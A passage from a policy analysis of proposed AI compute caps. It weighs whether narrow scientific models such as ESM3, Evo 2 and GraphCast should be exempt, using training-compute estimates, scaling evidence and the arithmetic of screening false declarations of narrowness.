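The SAFE AI Act comes nearer to a compute cap. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body in the Commerce Department, make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow, or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models", of which compute is the most obvious. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also proposes emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

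How such limits would treat a weather model depends on the meaning of "frontier". With California's definition, the weather model would be outside them at any size. With the Hawley and Blumenthal definition, it would be outside only until it passed the compute line. If narrow models were outside, a company working under a limit on inputs would have a reason to book some of its frontier compute as weather research. That is the same misclassification problem that Dean and Larsen raise about their disclosure scheme. (The application to this bill is a reconstruction.)

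### What a wrong classification costs

A lawmaker who adds a test of generality has to accept that somebody will sometimes apply it wrongly. A reporting law can live with this more easily than a ban can, because its mistakes are cheaper. (The argument that follows is a reconstruction.)

SB 53 places duties only on developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In practice, the developer is the first to decide whether the law covers its model. If it wrongly decides that a general model is narrow, the public goes without some safety documents and incident reports until somebody notices. The state can then demand them and seek a fine. If a cautious weather company wrongly decides that it is covered, it publishes unnecessary documents. Either mistake can do harm before anyone corrects it, but the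 state does not have to get every case right at the start.

If a general model passes as narrow under a ban that exempts narrow systems, its developer can train what the ban was meant to prevent. The authority can punish the developer, but the weights may already have been copied. A narrow model that fails the test never gets trained, and people lose its benefits. Suppose 100 developers declare their models narrow and one of them is lying. If the authority believes them all, it misses one set of reports under a reporting law, while under a ban it lets one forbidden model be trained. If it believes none of them, 99 developers file needless reports under a reporting law, while under a ban they lose legitimate projects.

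Greater stakes do not by themselves count against an exemption. Let p be the chance that a model declared narrow is really general, L the loss from wrongly exempting a general model, and M the loss from wrongly restricting a narrow one. An exemption is worth having when

p × L < (1 − p) × M

If a ban made both losses a thousand times larger than under a reporting law, the result of the inequality would not change, but an accurate test would be more valuable. An exemption becomes harder to defend if L grows faster than M, as people who fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction believe it does. It also becomes harder to defend if p rises. A ban probably raises p, because a false declaration would let a developer pursue a forbidden project rather than just avoid paperwork.

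The same reasoning explains why the Risk Evaluation Act doesn't need a test of generality. Testing a large weather model for deception would waste some time and money, but the developer could still train the model and, after complying, release it. The Act's definition could do much more damage if Congress later reused it in a law that forbids training. California's definition has the opposite problem, since it leaves the first judgement to the developer and would be a weak basis for a ban.

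## How much compute do narrow systems use, and what does more of it buy?

Most narrow scientific models are trained with far less compute than the proposed caps allow. Two known exceptions are ESM3, the protein model that sits between narrow and general, and Evo 2, a model of DNA. Each took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the MIRI agreement would have forbidden both without an exemption. Several smaller models would have needed approval from the agreement's inspectors, which is required starting at 10²² FLOP.

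The cost to science depends on what researchers gain from larger models. In biology the gain varies a great deal from task to task.

### Where the known models fall

Many developers of narrow systems publish no compute figures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, surveyed 1,196 biology models for a 2026 report and found compute estimates for only a small subset. Those estimates ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP.

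*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, has the best single comparison of training compute. It lists estimates of 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the largest version of Evo 2, 1.07 × 10²⁴ for ESM3, 6.0 × 10²³ for a protein model called xTrimo, and 1.26 × 10²² for the earlier Evo 1. The Evo 2 figure is six times the model's 40.3 billion parameters times its 9.3 trillion training tokens, which is the formula the European Commission uses. The same formula gives about 9.4 × 10²² FLOP for the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters and 6.6 × 10²¹ for the version with 1 billion.

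The formula does not suit protein-structure and weather models, whose designs are different, but their chips and training time set an upper limit on the compute they used. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about 11 days on 128 cores of its TPU v3 chips, which could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time. A model with AlphaFold 3's design takes about 11 days to train on 128 graphics chips. If those are Nvidia A100s, the limit is 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, and a run at half the chips' peak speed would use 1.9 × 10²² FLOP. AlphaGenome, which predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity, takes only about four hours to train.

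Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained the weather model GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips (*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*). Those chips could perform at most about 2 × 10²² FLOP in that time. The training run probably used less, because Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* that GraphCast uses its hardware poorly.

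ESMC 6B, a protein model from the non-profit biomedical research organisation Biohub, is among the largest narrow scientific models released in 2026. Its model card, Biohub's *ESMC 6B*, gives its training compute as 2.37 × 10²³ FLOP. The project's web page, Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*, gives 1.26 × 10²² FLOP for each of the model's three sizes. The same figure cannot be right for all three, because they were trained on the same number of tokens and the largest has twenty times as many parameters as the smallest. The formula gives 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest, close to the model card's figure, and 1.1 × 10²² for the smallest.

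| System | Task | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Position under the MIRI limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Board games | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | Published estimate | Below 10²², no approval |
| AlphaGenome | Effects of DNA changes | Below 10²² | Training time | Below 10²², no approval |
| Evo 2, 1 billion parameters | DNA | 6.6 × 10²¹ | Formula | Below 10²², no approval |
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structure | At most 7 × 10²¹ | Chips and time | Below 10²², no approval |
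| GraphCast | Weather | At most 2 × 10²² | Chips and time | Close to the approval line |
| Evo 1 | DNA | 1.26 × 10²² | Published estimate | Between the lines, approval needed |
| AlphaFold 3 design | Structure of proteins and other molecules | About 2 to 4 × 10²² | Chips and time | Between the lines, approval needed |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | DNA | 9.4 × 10²² | Formula | Between the lines, approval needed |
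| ESMC 6B | Proteins | 2.37 × 10²³ | Developer's figure | Between the lines, approval needed |
| xTrimo | Proteins | 6.0 × 10²³ | Published estimate | Between the lines, approval needed |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Published estimate | Above 10²⁴, carve-out needed |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | DNA | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | Published estimate | Above 10²⁴, carve-out needed |

General-purpose models use much more training compute than narrow ones. Brixi and colleagues estimate that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.64 × 10²⁵ FLOP, sixteen times as much as Evo 2. Epoch AI estimates that the largest biology training runs use about a hundredth of the compute of frontier general-purpose runs.

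Epoch AI's low figure for AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go, must leave out most of the games played to produce training data. Epoch lists 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations and 5,064 chips for the run. About 5,000 of the chips played games, and 64 adjusted the network. If all of them had shared the operations, each would have finished in a few minutes. A regulator who counted the compute behind generated data, as the European Commission does, would get a much larger number. Game-playing systems can use a lot of compute in any case. Rahman, Owen and You found 81 models above 10²³ FLOP, including AlphaGo, which played only Go.

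There are few public figures for the compute used to train driving, robotics and video models. Epoch AI can often estimate a language model's compute from its benchmark scores, but it found fewer standard benchmarks for image and video models. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for H100 chips, a driving company with 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. A company that trains on large amounts of video could therefore pass the cap easily, and driving may be a more important case than biology. MIRI uses self-driving vehicles as an example of a safe activity, which fits that guess.

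### The two models above the cap

ESM3 exceeds the cap by only 7%, and its developer, EvolutionaryScale, rounds its training compute to 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Commission would accept a 30% error in such an estimate, so nobody could be sure from the published figure alone whether the model exceeds the cap.

The token count matters too. EvolutionaryScale lists 98 billion parameters and 771 billion unique tokens for ESM3, for which the formula gives only 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP. To reach 1.07 × 10²⁴, the model must have gone through its data more than twice. An authority that knew the size of the data set but not the number of passes would have estimated that ESM3 was well under the cap.

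EvolutionaryScale could have kept ESM3 under the cap by stopping the training run about 7% early, probably with little effect on the result. So ESM3 is a weak example of a cap stopping science.

Evo 2 is a stronger example, because its developers would have had to cut its compute by more than half. They could have kept the same number of parameters and trained on about 4.1 trillion tokens, less than half of the 8.8 trillion in their data set, or kept the same number of tokens and trained a model with about 18 billion parameters.

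The second option might have sacrificed little performance. The developers have since released a version with 20 billion parameters which, according to the notes in the *Evo 2* code repository, has "40B-level performance with double the speed". Training a model of that size from scratch on the same tokens would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over the cap, but the model might not perform as well. If the developers made the 20-billion version from the larger one, a rule that counts all contributing compute would also count the larger model's training run, which the second option was meant to avoid.

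Adjusting for number formats would not bring Evo 2 under the MIRI agreement's limit. Brixi and colleagues ran many of its layers in an 8-bit format, and converting those operations to 16-bit ones would roughly halve their number. But the agreement uses the higher count, so the total would stay at 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations.

Miotti and Wasil's treaty might treat Evo 2 differently, because the treaty counts 32-bit operations. If an authority converted in proportion to the number of bits, Evo 2 would fall well below the treaty's threshold, and so would ESM3 if its developers mostly used 16-bit numbers. Without conversion, both would be above the threshold, and every laboratory with a copy of Evo 2 would have to delete it, because the treaty also bans possession.

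The MIRI agreement could also have stopped a smaller Evo 2. Its developers used a new design, StripedHyena 2, which trained up to three times as fast as a standard language-model design on very long sequences and reached a lower prediction error on DNA. Until the agency put that design on its whitelist, the 7-billion version would have been illegal as well, at less than a tenth of the cap. (This is an inference from the whitelist rule.)

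Training Evo 2 took far more chip time than its FLOP count suggests. According to *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, the run lasted several months on more than 2,000 H100 chips. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 2,000 H100s would perform the model's 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations in about 13 days. The rest of the time may have gone on slower calculation, smaller versions of the model, tests and restarts.

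MIRI estimates that a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, while Epoch AI's 2026 survey puts the cost in the high millions. Renting 2,000 chips for three months at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $8.6 million. A laboratory that doesn't qualify for an exemption would probably be giving up a project on that scale.

### What larger models buy in biology

The studies available now suggest that scaling laws hold for some biological tasks and fail for others.

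Protein language models are trained to predict hidden amino acids, the units that make up a protein, from the rest of the sequence. Larger models do this better and learn more about the protein's shape. Biohub trained ESMC with 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters and tested whether each model's internal data revealed which parts of a folded protein touch. Accuracy rose steadily with training compute, and Biohub reports "non-diminishing returns to scale up to 6 billion parameters". Alex Rives, who leads science at Biohub, is a prominent advocate of scaling. The introduction to *ESM*, an interview with Rives on the Latent Space podcast, presents the ESM series as evidence that protein models improve predictably with compute.

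Better training also helped. Biohub found that the 300-million-parameter model did about as well as a 650-million-parameter model from the previous generation, ESM2, and that the 600-million-parameter model came close to the largest ESM2 model, which has 15 billion.

Scaling works much less well for predicting fitness, meaning how well a protein functions after a mutation. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, compared six sizes of ESM2, from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, on 154 laboratory experiments in which biologists measured the effects of many mutations. The 650-million-parameter model beat both larger ones. In two other model families, a 3-billion-parameter version of xTrimo also outperformed the 100-billion version, and ProGen3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters outperformed one with 46 billion.

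Hou and colleagues explain the decline by the way these models score a mutation. The model assigns a probability to each of the 20 possible amino acids at a position, and the score is

score = log(probability of the mutant ÷ probability of the original)

A score near zero means the mutation looks harmless, and a strongly negative score means it looks damaging. Suppose the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.30, one alternative 0.10 and another 0.001. The scores are about −1.1 and −5.7, so the model rates the second mutation as more damaging. If a very small model gives all 20 amino acids the same probability, every mutation scores zero. If a very large model gives the original a probability near 1, every mutation looks very damaging. Larger models predict natural proteins more confidently because they are trained to do so, but past a certain point the extra confidence makes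 them worse at telling mutations apart.

For the tumour-suppressing protein PTEN, an ESM2 model with 150 million parameters ranked mutations best. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.55 with measured cell growth, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, while the smallest and largest models both scored below 0.3. Across all 154 experiments, performance peaked when the model gave each original amino acid a probability of about 0.3. Models of every size did about equally well in that range, which suggests that extra parameters did not help even when they did no harm.

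xTrimo, at 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP, is the third-largest model in the table, but a version with about a thirtieth of its parameters is better at an important scientific task. Simple methods that combine a protein's known shape with the sequences of its relatives also beat language models with billions of parameters. But Hou and colleagues accept that scaling has helped with structure prediction, so a biologist who wants to predict a protein's shape may lose more from a cap than one who wants to predict a mutation's effect.

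### Whether data or compute runs out first

Researchers also disagree about why protein models stop improving. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024) found that training reached a plateau regardless of model or data set size. A single pass through the data, stopped when the model no longer improved, worked about as well as training that used much more compute. The study ended with a plan to test larger models and data sets, so it leaves open whether more varied data would have moved the plateau.

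*Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, which covers experiments on more than 300 models with up to 10.7 billion parameters, gives some reason to think that more compute can keep improving protein models if they have enough varied data. Training repeatedly on the usual protein database brought diminishing returns in one type of model and led the other type to memorise the data. Adding sequences from metagenomes, the mixed DNA of microbes in places such as soil and seawater, avoided both problems.

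*Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* tested models trained on yearly snapshots of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. Later, larger snapshots generally improved predictions of protein function, with no sign of saturation, though predictions got worse in some years. The full paper, *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025), cites a study by Lourie and colleagues in which only 39% of 46 tasks scaled predictably. A model can therefore keep improving at its training task without improving at the task scientists need it for.

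Companies are more optimistic. Fortune (2025) reported that Profluent, the company behind ProGen3, had found scaling laws for protein design, mostly concerning the amount of training data. Profluent had used 3.4 billion sequences, and its chief executive, Ali Madani, argued that protein developers were far from running out of data. Madani was selling the models, and Hou and colleagues found that the largest ProGen3 predicted fitness less well than smaller versions. But Profluent's main business is designing new proteins, and fitness tests only partly measure a model's ability to do that.

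The performance of the DNA models depends heavily on the choice of training data. Brixi and colleagues found that training Evo 2 on raw genomes of animals and plants worked badly, because most of that DNA lies outside genes. They concentrated on regions in and around genes and gave repetitive stretches a tenth of the normal weight. Larger models had lower prediction error, and the 40-billion-parameter version did better than the 7-billion one on some tests, such as predicting how quickly messenger RNA decays. For other tests, the team relied on the smaller model, which took about 4% of the compute to train.

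Scale may also have given Evo 2 the more general ability to learn a pattern from examples in its prompt, as large language models do. Breslow and colleagues, whose work appears in Arc Institute's 2026 progress report *Evo 2*, tested this and found that the model could do it, and that it outperformed Qwen3 language models of similar size. Evo 2 learned only from DNA, and this ability doesn't let it write an essay. But people had associated the skill with human language, and it appeared in a model that most inspectors would class as narrow.

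### Weather models

The returns to scale look stronger in weather forecasting. Yu and colleagues studied several models at different sizes and amounts of data. For Aurora, which has about 1.3 billion parameters, ten times more training data cut the error on unseen weather by up to a factor of 3.2. At that rate, error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data.

The record of past weather is limited, so Aurora's developers trained it mostly on the output of physical simulations, and they found that a more varied mixture of training data improved its forecasts. Forecasters can always simulate more weather if they have the computers, so there is no obvious point at which a weather model would run out of data, whereas some protein models appear to run out.

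If GraphCast took 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, a cap of 10²⁴ would still allow about fifty times as much compute. A model of the same size trained on ten times as much data would use 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so its developers would need approval but not an exemption from the cap. The example in earlier sections of a weather model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 500 times as much compute as GraphCast, and nothing suggests that anyone has trained such a model.

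Yu and colleagues measured prediction error, and a lower error does not translate directly into extra days of useful forecast or fewer deaths in storms. The case for a larger weather model would have to rest on those benefits, which would also be the easiest for a national weather service to show if it wanted an exemption from compute limits.

### Compute for running a finished model

A training cap does not limit how much compute people use to run a model after training. That compute is increasingly useful in biology, because many tools give better results when they generate a large number of answers and keep the best.

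ESMFold2, which Biohub built on ESMC 6B, predicts protein structures. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that ESMFold2's accuracy on antibodies attached to their targets rose from 49% to 65% when it produced 1,000 candidate structures and picked among them by its own confidence score. A version with half as many layers also reached 65% with 1,000 candidates. So a developer who could not train a larger model could get some of the same benefit by running a smaller one for longer.

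Brixi and colleagues similarly used other models to score partial DNA sequences as Evo 2 wrote them, keeping the promising ones. This let them control which stretches of the DNA a cell could read, well enough to spell out short messages in Morse code. When biologists later put the sequences into mouse cells, the results closely matched the predicted pattern.

Researchers can also adapt a finished model with very little training. Arc Institute reports that scientists fine-tuned Evo models on thousands of genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the 285 viruses they designed worked in the laboratory. Each genome has about 5,400 letters. Assuming 10,000 genomes, one pass of the 7-billion-parameter model through them takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so even a hundred passes would use less than a hundredth of the MIRI limit on post-training. Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 models in its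 survey were adaptations of existing ones, and ESM2 was the model most often adapted.

A larger adaptation could exceed the agreement's cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. Brixi and colleagues trained Evo 2 first on short stretches of DNA and then on stretches of up to a million letters. The second stage used 600 billion tokens, or about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest version, so it would exceed the cap if scientists did the same to a model that existed before the agreement.

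Freedom to run a model also depends on access to chips, which the MIRI agreement would monitor and could restrict. The largest version of Evo 2, Brixi and colleagues' model, needs several H100s to run. Some tools can run without that hardware. For example, another group condensed Evo 2 into a small program for studying how DNA folds, which according to Arc Institute cut time and memory by a factor of 500.

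### How much science would a cap stop?

There is fairly good evidence that a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would do little harm to science at present. Only two models in the table exceed it; one does so by a small margin, and the other has a close substitute. Epoch AI concludes in its survey that progress in biological AI "seems more constrained by data availability and quality than by raw compute". Villalobos and Atanasov, also of Epoch AI, found in 2025 that the compute and data used to train biological models grew quickly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly afterwards.

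Survey evidence of this kind can miss models that companies keep private. Epoch AI says it has little insight into models that biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms build in-house, and such firms have the money and the reason to train large ones. This evidence also doesn't cover driving, where compute is more likely to matter.

Compute was still growing despite the slowdown. Epoch AI estimated that training compute had grown 3.7 times a year since 2021 for the largest protein and DNA language models, and 2.2 times a year since 2022 for specialised models such as AlphaFold. If the second trend held, a successor to AlphaFold 3, which took about 2 × 10²² FLOP in 2024, would reach the cap around 2029. That date is very uncertain, because Epoch AI's range for specialised models runs from 1.1 to 7.4 times a year. The low end puts the date more than forty years away, and the high end puts it in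 2026. Growth of 3.7 times a year from Evo 2 would have led to a language model trained with about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by early 2026, but Epoch AI's survey found none that large.

New data could start the growth again. Biohub announced in 2026 that it, the US Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and other funders would commit nearly $2 billion to produce biological data for AI. Language model developers usually increase the number of parameters in proportion to the amount of data, so ten times the data takes a hundred times the compute. If protein developers did the same, they could only double ESMC 6B's data before reaching the cap, and ten times the data would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These figures are calculated from the language model rule, which may not hold for proteins. Even if a lack of biological data makes a compute cap harmless now, the cap could limit protein models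 once more data arrive.

Governments also plan to build larger scientific models. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to train scientific foundation models on federal data with the national laboratories' supercomputers. The executive order sets no compute target, so we can't tell from it whether any planned model would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. But such a model is most likely to come from a programme with supercomputers and a mandate to use them. The programme would also give the United States a strong interest in exemptions that China could veto.

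The approval threshold at 10²² may be the greater burden. The models between 10²² and 10²⁴ include much of the best work in the field, from an AlphaFold 3 design to ESMC 6B. Universities produce most biology models, according to Epoch AI, and a university group training at this scale would have to report its code and data and wait for inspectors. Raising the threshold to 10²³ would exempt the AlphaFold 3 design, GraphCast and the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. The 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold for biological models at 10²³, and Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that xTrimo exceeded it sixfold.

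The loss would also grow if the cap fell. Five years of better general methods could push the cap down to about 4 × 10²¹, which would forbid new runs the size of GraphCast's or AlphaFold 3's, and possibly AlphaFold 2's. Methods for narrow models improve as well, as the small ESMC models show, so scientists could recover part of the loss. How much depends on whether their methods improve as fast as those for general models, and there is little evidence on that.

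An exemption for narrow systems wouldn't protect all the science that a cap would stop. General-purpose models produced many of the best-known scientific results of 2026, and they use far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. But if a ban stopped general models from improving, the exemption might become more valuable, because scientists would have to rely more on narrow models and each weather or protein model that the cap blocked would have fewer substitutes. (This too is a reconstruction.) The MIRI agreement would soften this effect by letting people keep using existing general models.

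## Why might one cap for every system be safer?

If narrow systems may exceed the cap, a developer could train a general model with more compute by passing it off as narrow. A uniform cap removes that incentive, so its supporters can argue that it guards against false declarations.

Nobody appears to have published this argument in full. The following reconstruction has five premises:

1. Some developers will falsely declare general models to be narrow.
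2. Tests of narrowness will miss some of these false declarations.
3. Inspectors can measure total compute without judging a model's purpose.
4. One missed general model could do irreversible harm, while delaying a scientific model does limited harm.
5. A model trained under the cap is not dangerous.

If all five are true, a false declaration that gets past the authority produces only a harmless model.

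Eliezer Yudkowsky comes closest to this position in his 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. Given a free hand, he might exempt AI trained solely on problems in biology, as long as it did not learn from internet text or become able to talk or plan. But he would drop the exemption immediately if it made the ban any harder to agree on. He is concerned more with simplicity than with false declarations.

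Other advocates of a ban, including Scher and colleagues, would allow exemptions. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that a ban should permit some runs in narrow, safe domains if monitors can verify that only approved work is running. Barnett also makes the fullest published case for the last two premises, though as a defence of compute caps in general.

### False declarations

No ban has yet tested developers' honesty, so the evidence is indirect. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fictional future in which companies secretly use general systems wherever they can pass them off as narrow. The need to pass as narrow limits what those systems can do, since one that was openly superhuman in many fields would attract attention. A developer that lied about a training run could avoid that limit by using the finished model in private.

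Nuclear inspectors routinely plan for deception. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, lists falsified records, tampering with surveillance equipment and obstruction of inspectors among the methods a state might use to hide that it has diverted nuclear material.

Developers may also be able to evade domain rules without lying. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points to the lower threshold that the 2023 US executive order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A developer could avoid that threshold by keeping biological data just under half of the total. An exemption for narrow biology models would reverse the incentive. A developer could add protein sequences to a large collection of text until they made up most of the data, and the model would still learn from all the text.

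Under a uniform cap, developers would gain nothing by misstating a model's purpose, but they could still understate its size or hide the training run. Defenders of the cap can argue that these lies are easier to expose, because an inspector can compare the claimed compute with the number of chips and how long they ran.

### What a test of narrowness would miss

Suppose an authority exempts narrow systems and receives 200 applications a year for runs above the cap, two of which falsely describe the system as narrow. Its test catches 90% of false declarations and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured how well such a test would work.

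Each year the test flags about 10 of the 198 honest runs and, on average, 1.8 of the 2 false ones. About 85% of the flagged runs are therefore honest, and the authority needs some way to clear them. Over ten years, the test has a 90% chance of catching each of the 20 false declarations. The chance that it catches all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so there is about an 88% chance that at least one gets through.

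The ten-year risk depends on the number of false declarations, not the number of applicants. If the authority accepted applications only from national laboratories and public health bodies, for example, the total might fall to 20 a year. The risk would drop to 19% if false declarations fell in proportion, but it would stay at 88% if the same two dishonest developers found a way to qualify. Deterrence could also reduce the risk substantially, because a developer who expects a 90% chance of being caught may not try. If heavy penalties cut false declarations to one every five years, the risk would again be 19%.

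If a second test's errors are independent of the first's, and either test can flag a run, only 1% of false declarations pass. But the authority would then flag about 19 honest runs a year instead of 10. Requiring both tests to flag a run would nearly eliminate false alarms, but more false declarations would pass.

| Change to the example | Honest runs flagged per year | Chance that a false run passes within ten years |
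|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 88% |
| 20 applicants, with false declarations falling in proportion | 1 | 19% |
| 20 applicants, 2 of them still false | 1 | 88% |
| Two independent tests, either of which can flag a run | 19 | 18% |
| Two independent tests, both of which must flag it | 0.5 | 98.5% |
| Two tests, either of which can flag a run, but with a disguise that beats both in 5% of false cases | 19 | 66% |

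The last row is probably the most realistic. The IAEA distinguishes random error, which repeated measurement reduces, from systematic error, which stays the same however often an inspector measures. A well-disguised data set causes systematic error, because if one inspector overlooks hidden text in a file of protein sequences, a second using the same method will probably overlook it too.

Sampling would not save the authority much work either. The IAEA estimates how many items to check with the formula

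n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, β the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and D the number of items that a thief would have to take. For nuclear material, finding one falsified item exposes the scheme. With 200 runs, 2 of them false, and β of 10%, an authority would have to examine 137 runs to have a 90% chance of finding at least one false run. But either false run could produce a dangerous model. To have a 90% chance of examining any particular one, the authority would have to examine 180 of the 200.

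Nuclear inspectors have worked with explicit error rates for decades. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed numerical goals in 1977 for the probabilities of detection and false alarm, as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. An AI authority could publish similar goals. To keep the ten-year risk below 5% in the example, its test would have to catch about 99.7% of false declarations.

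Having many applicants would also strain the authority. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that about 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that the yearly increase will keep growing. Most of those would be general models, which a ban would stop. But any fixed threshold covers more training runs as hardware gets cheaper. With 400 narrow applicants a year, 4 of them false, the ten-year risk would be 98.5%.

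### Counting without judging purpose

Hooker doubts that training compute is as easy to count as supporters of compute limits suggest. Some models consist of several sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them on each input. Most rules do not specify whether to count all the experts. Developers also combine separately trained models by averaging them. For example, a forecaster might average ten weather models trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP each. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the result would be legal only if each model counted separately. Developers also often continue training models that others have released, so a model's total compute may be spread across several companies.

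An authority can close these gaps with accounting rules written in advance. Hooker, for instance, recommends counting every expert, and Scher and colleagues define a training run to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches over training settings. The same rules would apply to a chatbot and a weather model. Deciding whether a model is narrow is harder, because a developer can change the data or the design in response to any definition.

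A uniform cap still requires some judgement about purpose. It applies to AI training, so an inspector has to distinguish training from other work on the same chips, such as a physics simulation, and a developer could try to disguise one as the other. Scher and colleagues would let the agency restrict the precision of chips' arithmetic, partly to separate AI from other work. AI and other work probably differ more than two training runs on different data do.

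### One missed model against many delayed ones

Barnett argues for stopping dangerous models before they are trained because nobody can reliably undo the training afterwards. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary disk. Even if a government deleted every copy, it probably couldn't prove this to its rivals, so they would have to monitor small clusters everywhere. Barnett considers creating a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could recover if a developer subverted chip monitoring.

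Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence must not happen "even once", and contrast this with nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states low, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons outside it. By Scher and colleagues' standard, a ban on superintelligence with the same record would have failed.

The other half of the premise, that a cap only delays benefits, is weaker. If a patient dies because a drug model came too late, that loss is also irreversible, and Scher and colleagues expect their ban might last for decades. Defenders can reply that scientists could train a smaller model in the meantime, and the known models suggest that few projects would currently lose much.

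In the example, about 188 honest runs and an average of 0.2 false ones pass the test each year, or 940 honest runs for each false one. A uniform cap is therefore better only if one missed general model does more than 940 times as much harm as blocking one honest project. If only one missed model in ten would do serious harm, the threshold rises to 9,400 times.

People who think a missed model could cause human extinction will find either figure far too low to justify an exemption, while those who think it would probably be another commercial chatbot will find both more than high enough. The screening arithmetic can't settle that disagreement, but it does show that a better test, one that caught 99% of false declarations, would by itself raise the ratio from 940 to about 9,400.

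### Does the cap keep models harmless?

The backstop fails if a model trained under the cap can be dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expected models below it to be safe with mid-2025 algorithms, and because it left a margin for better ones. That judgement becomes less reliable as algorithms improve.

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as MIRI assumes in the draft, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve after two years what took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. To hold capability constant, the authority would have to lower the cap ninefold, to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. If the cap applied to every system, this would stop new training runs as large as those of the protein models ESMC 6B and xTrimo, which the original cap allows with approval.

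The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released from 2012 to 2023, and it covers only pre-training. Most newer estimates are higher:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, gives a range of two to six times a year.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale of ability and arrives at a main estimate of six times a year. As a check, its researchers also looked for later models that matched an earlier level with less compute and fitted a line through them.
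- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits lines through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least compute. The median line gives 16 times a year and a weighted average gives 60. Allowing for other evidence, it predicts about 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.
- In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and settled on about ten times a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

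The next table applies these rates to MIRI's cap. The last column shows when the cap would fall to 10²² FLOP, about a week of computing for the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored. If the cap fell further, the authority would have to find and watch much smaller groups of chips.

| Progress per year | Source | Cap after two years (FLOP) | Years until the cap reaches 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
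| 3 times | 2024 study used in the MIRI draft | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.8 × 10²² | 2.6 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 10²² | 2.0 |
| 20 times | MIRI, 2025 estimate | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 1.5 |

The cap may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues compared it with the best models of August 2025, 16 months ago. If training efficiency has tripled each year since, 10²⁴ FLOP can now train a model that would have needed about 4 × 10²⁴ then, roughly the compute used for DeepSeek-R1. If efficiency has grown tenfold each year, the equivalent is 2 × 10²⁵. Matching DeepSeek-R1 would add little danger, since the MIRI agreement would let people keep using that model anyway. The danger of matching a model trained with five times as much compute is harder to dismiss.

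### How far to trust the estimates

All these numbers are uncertain. Ho found that published estimates of pre-training progress ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, once their error margins were included. Fitting a line to a few models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that implies 5¹²-fold (about 244 million-fold) progress a year.

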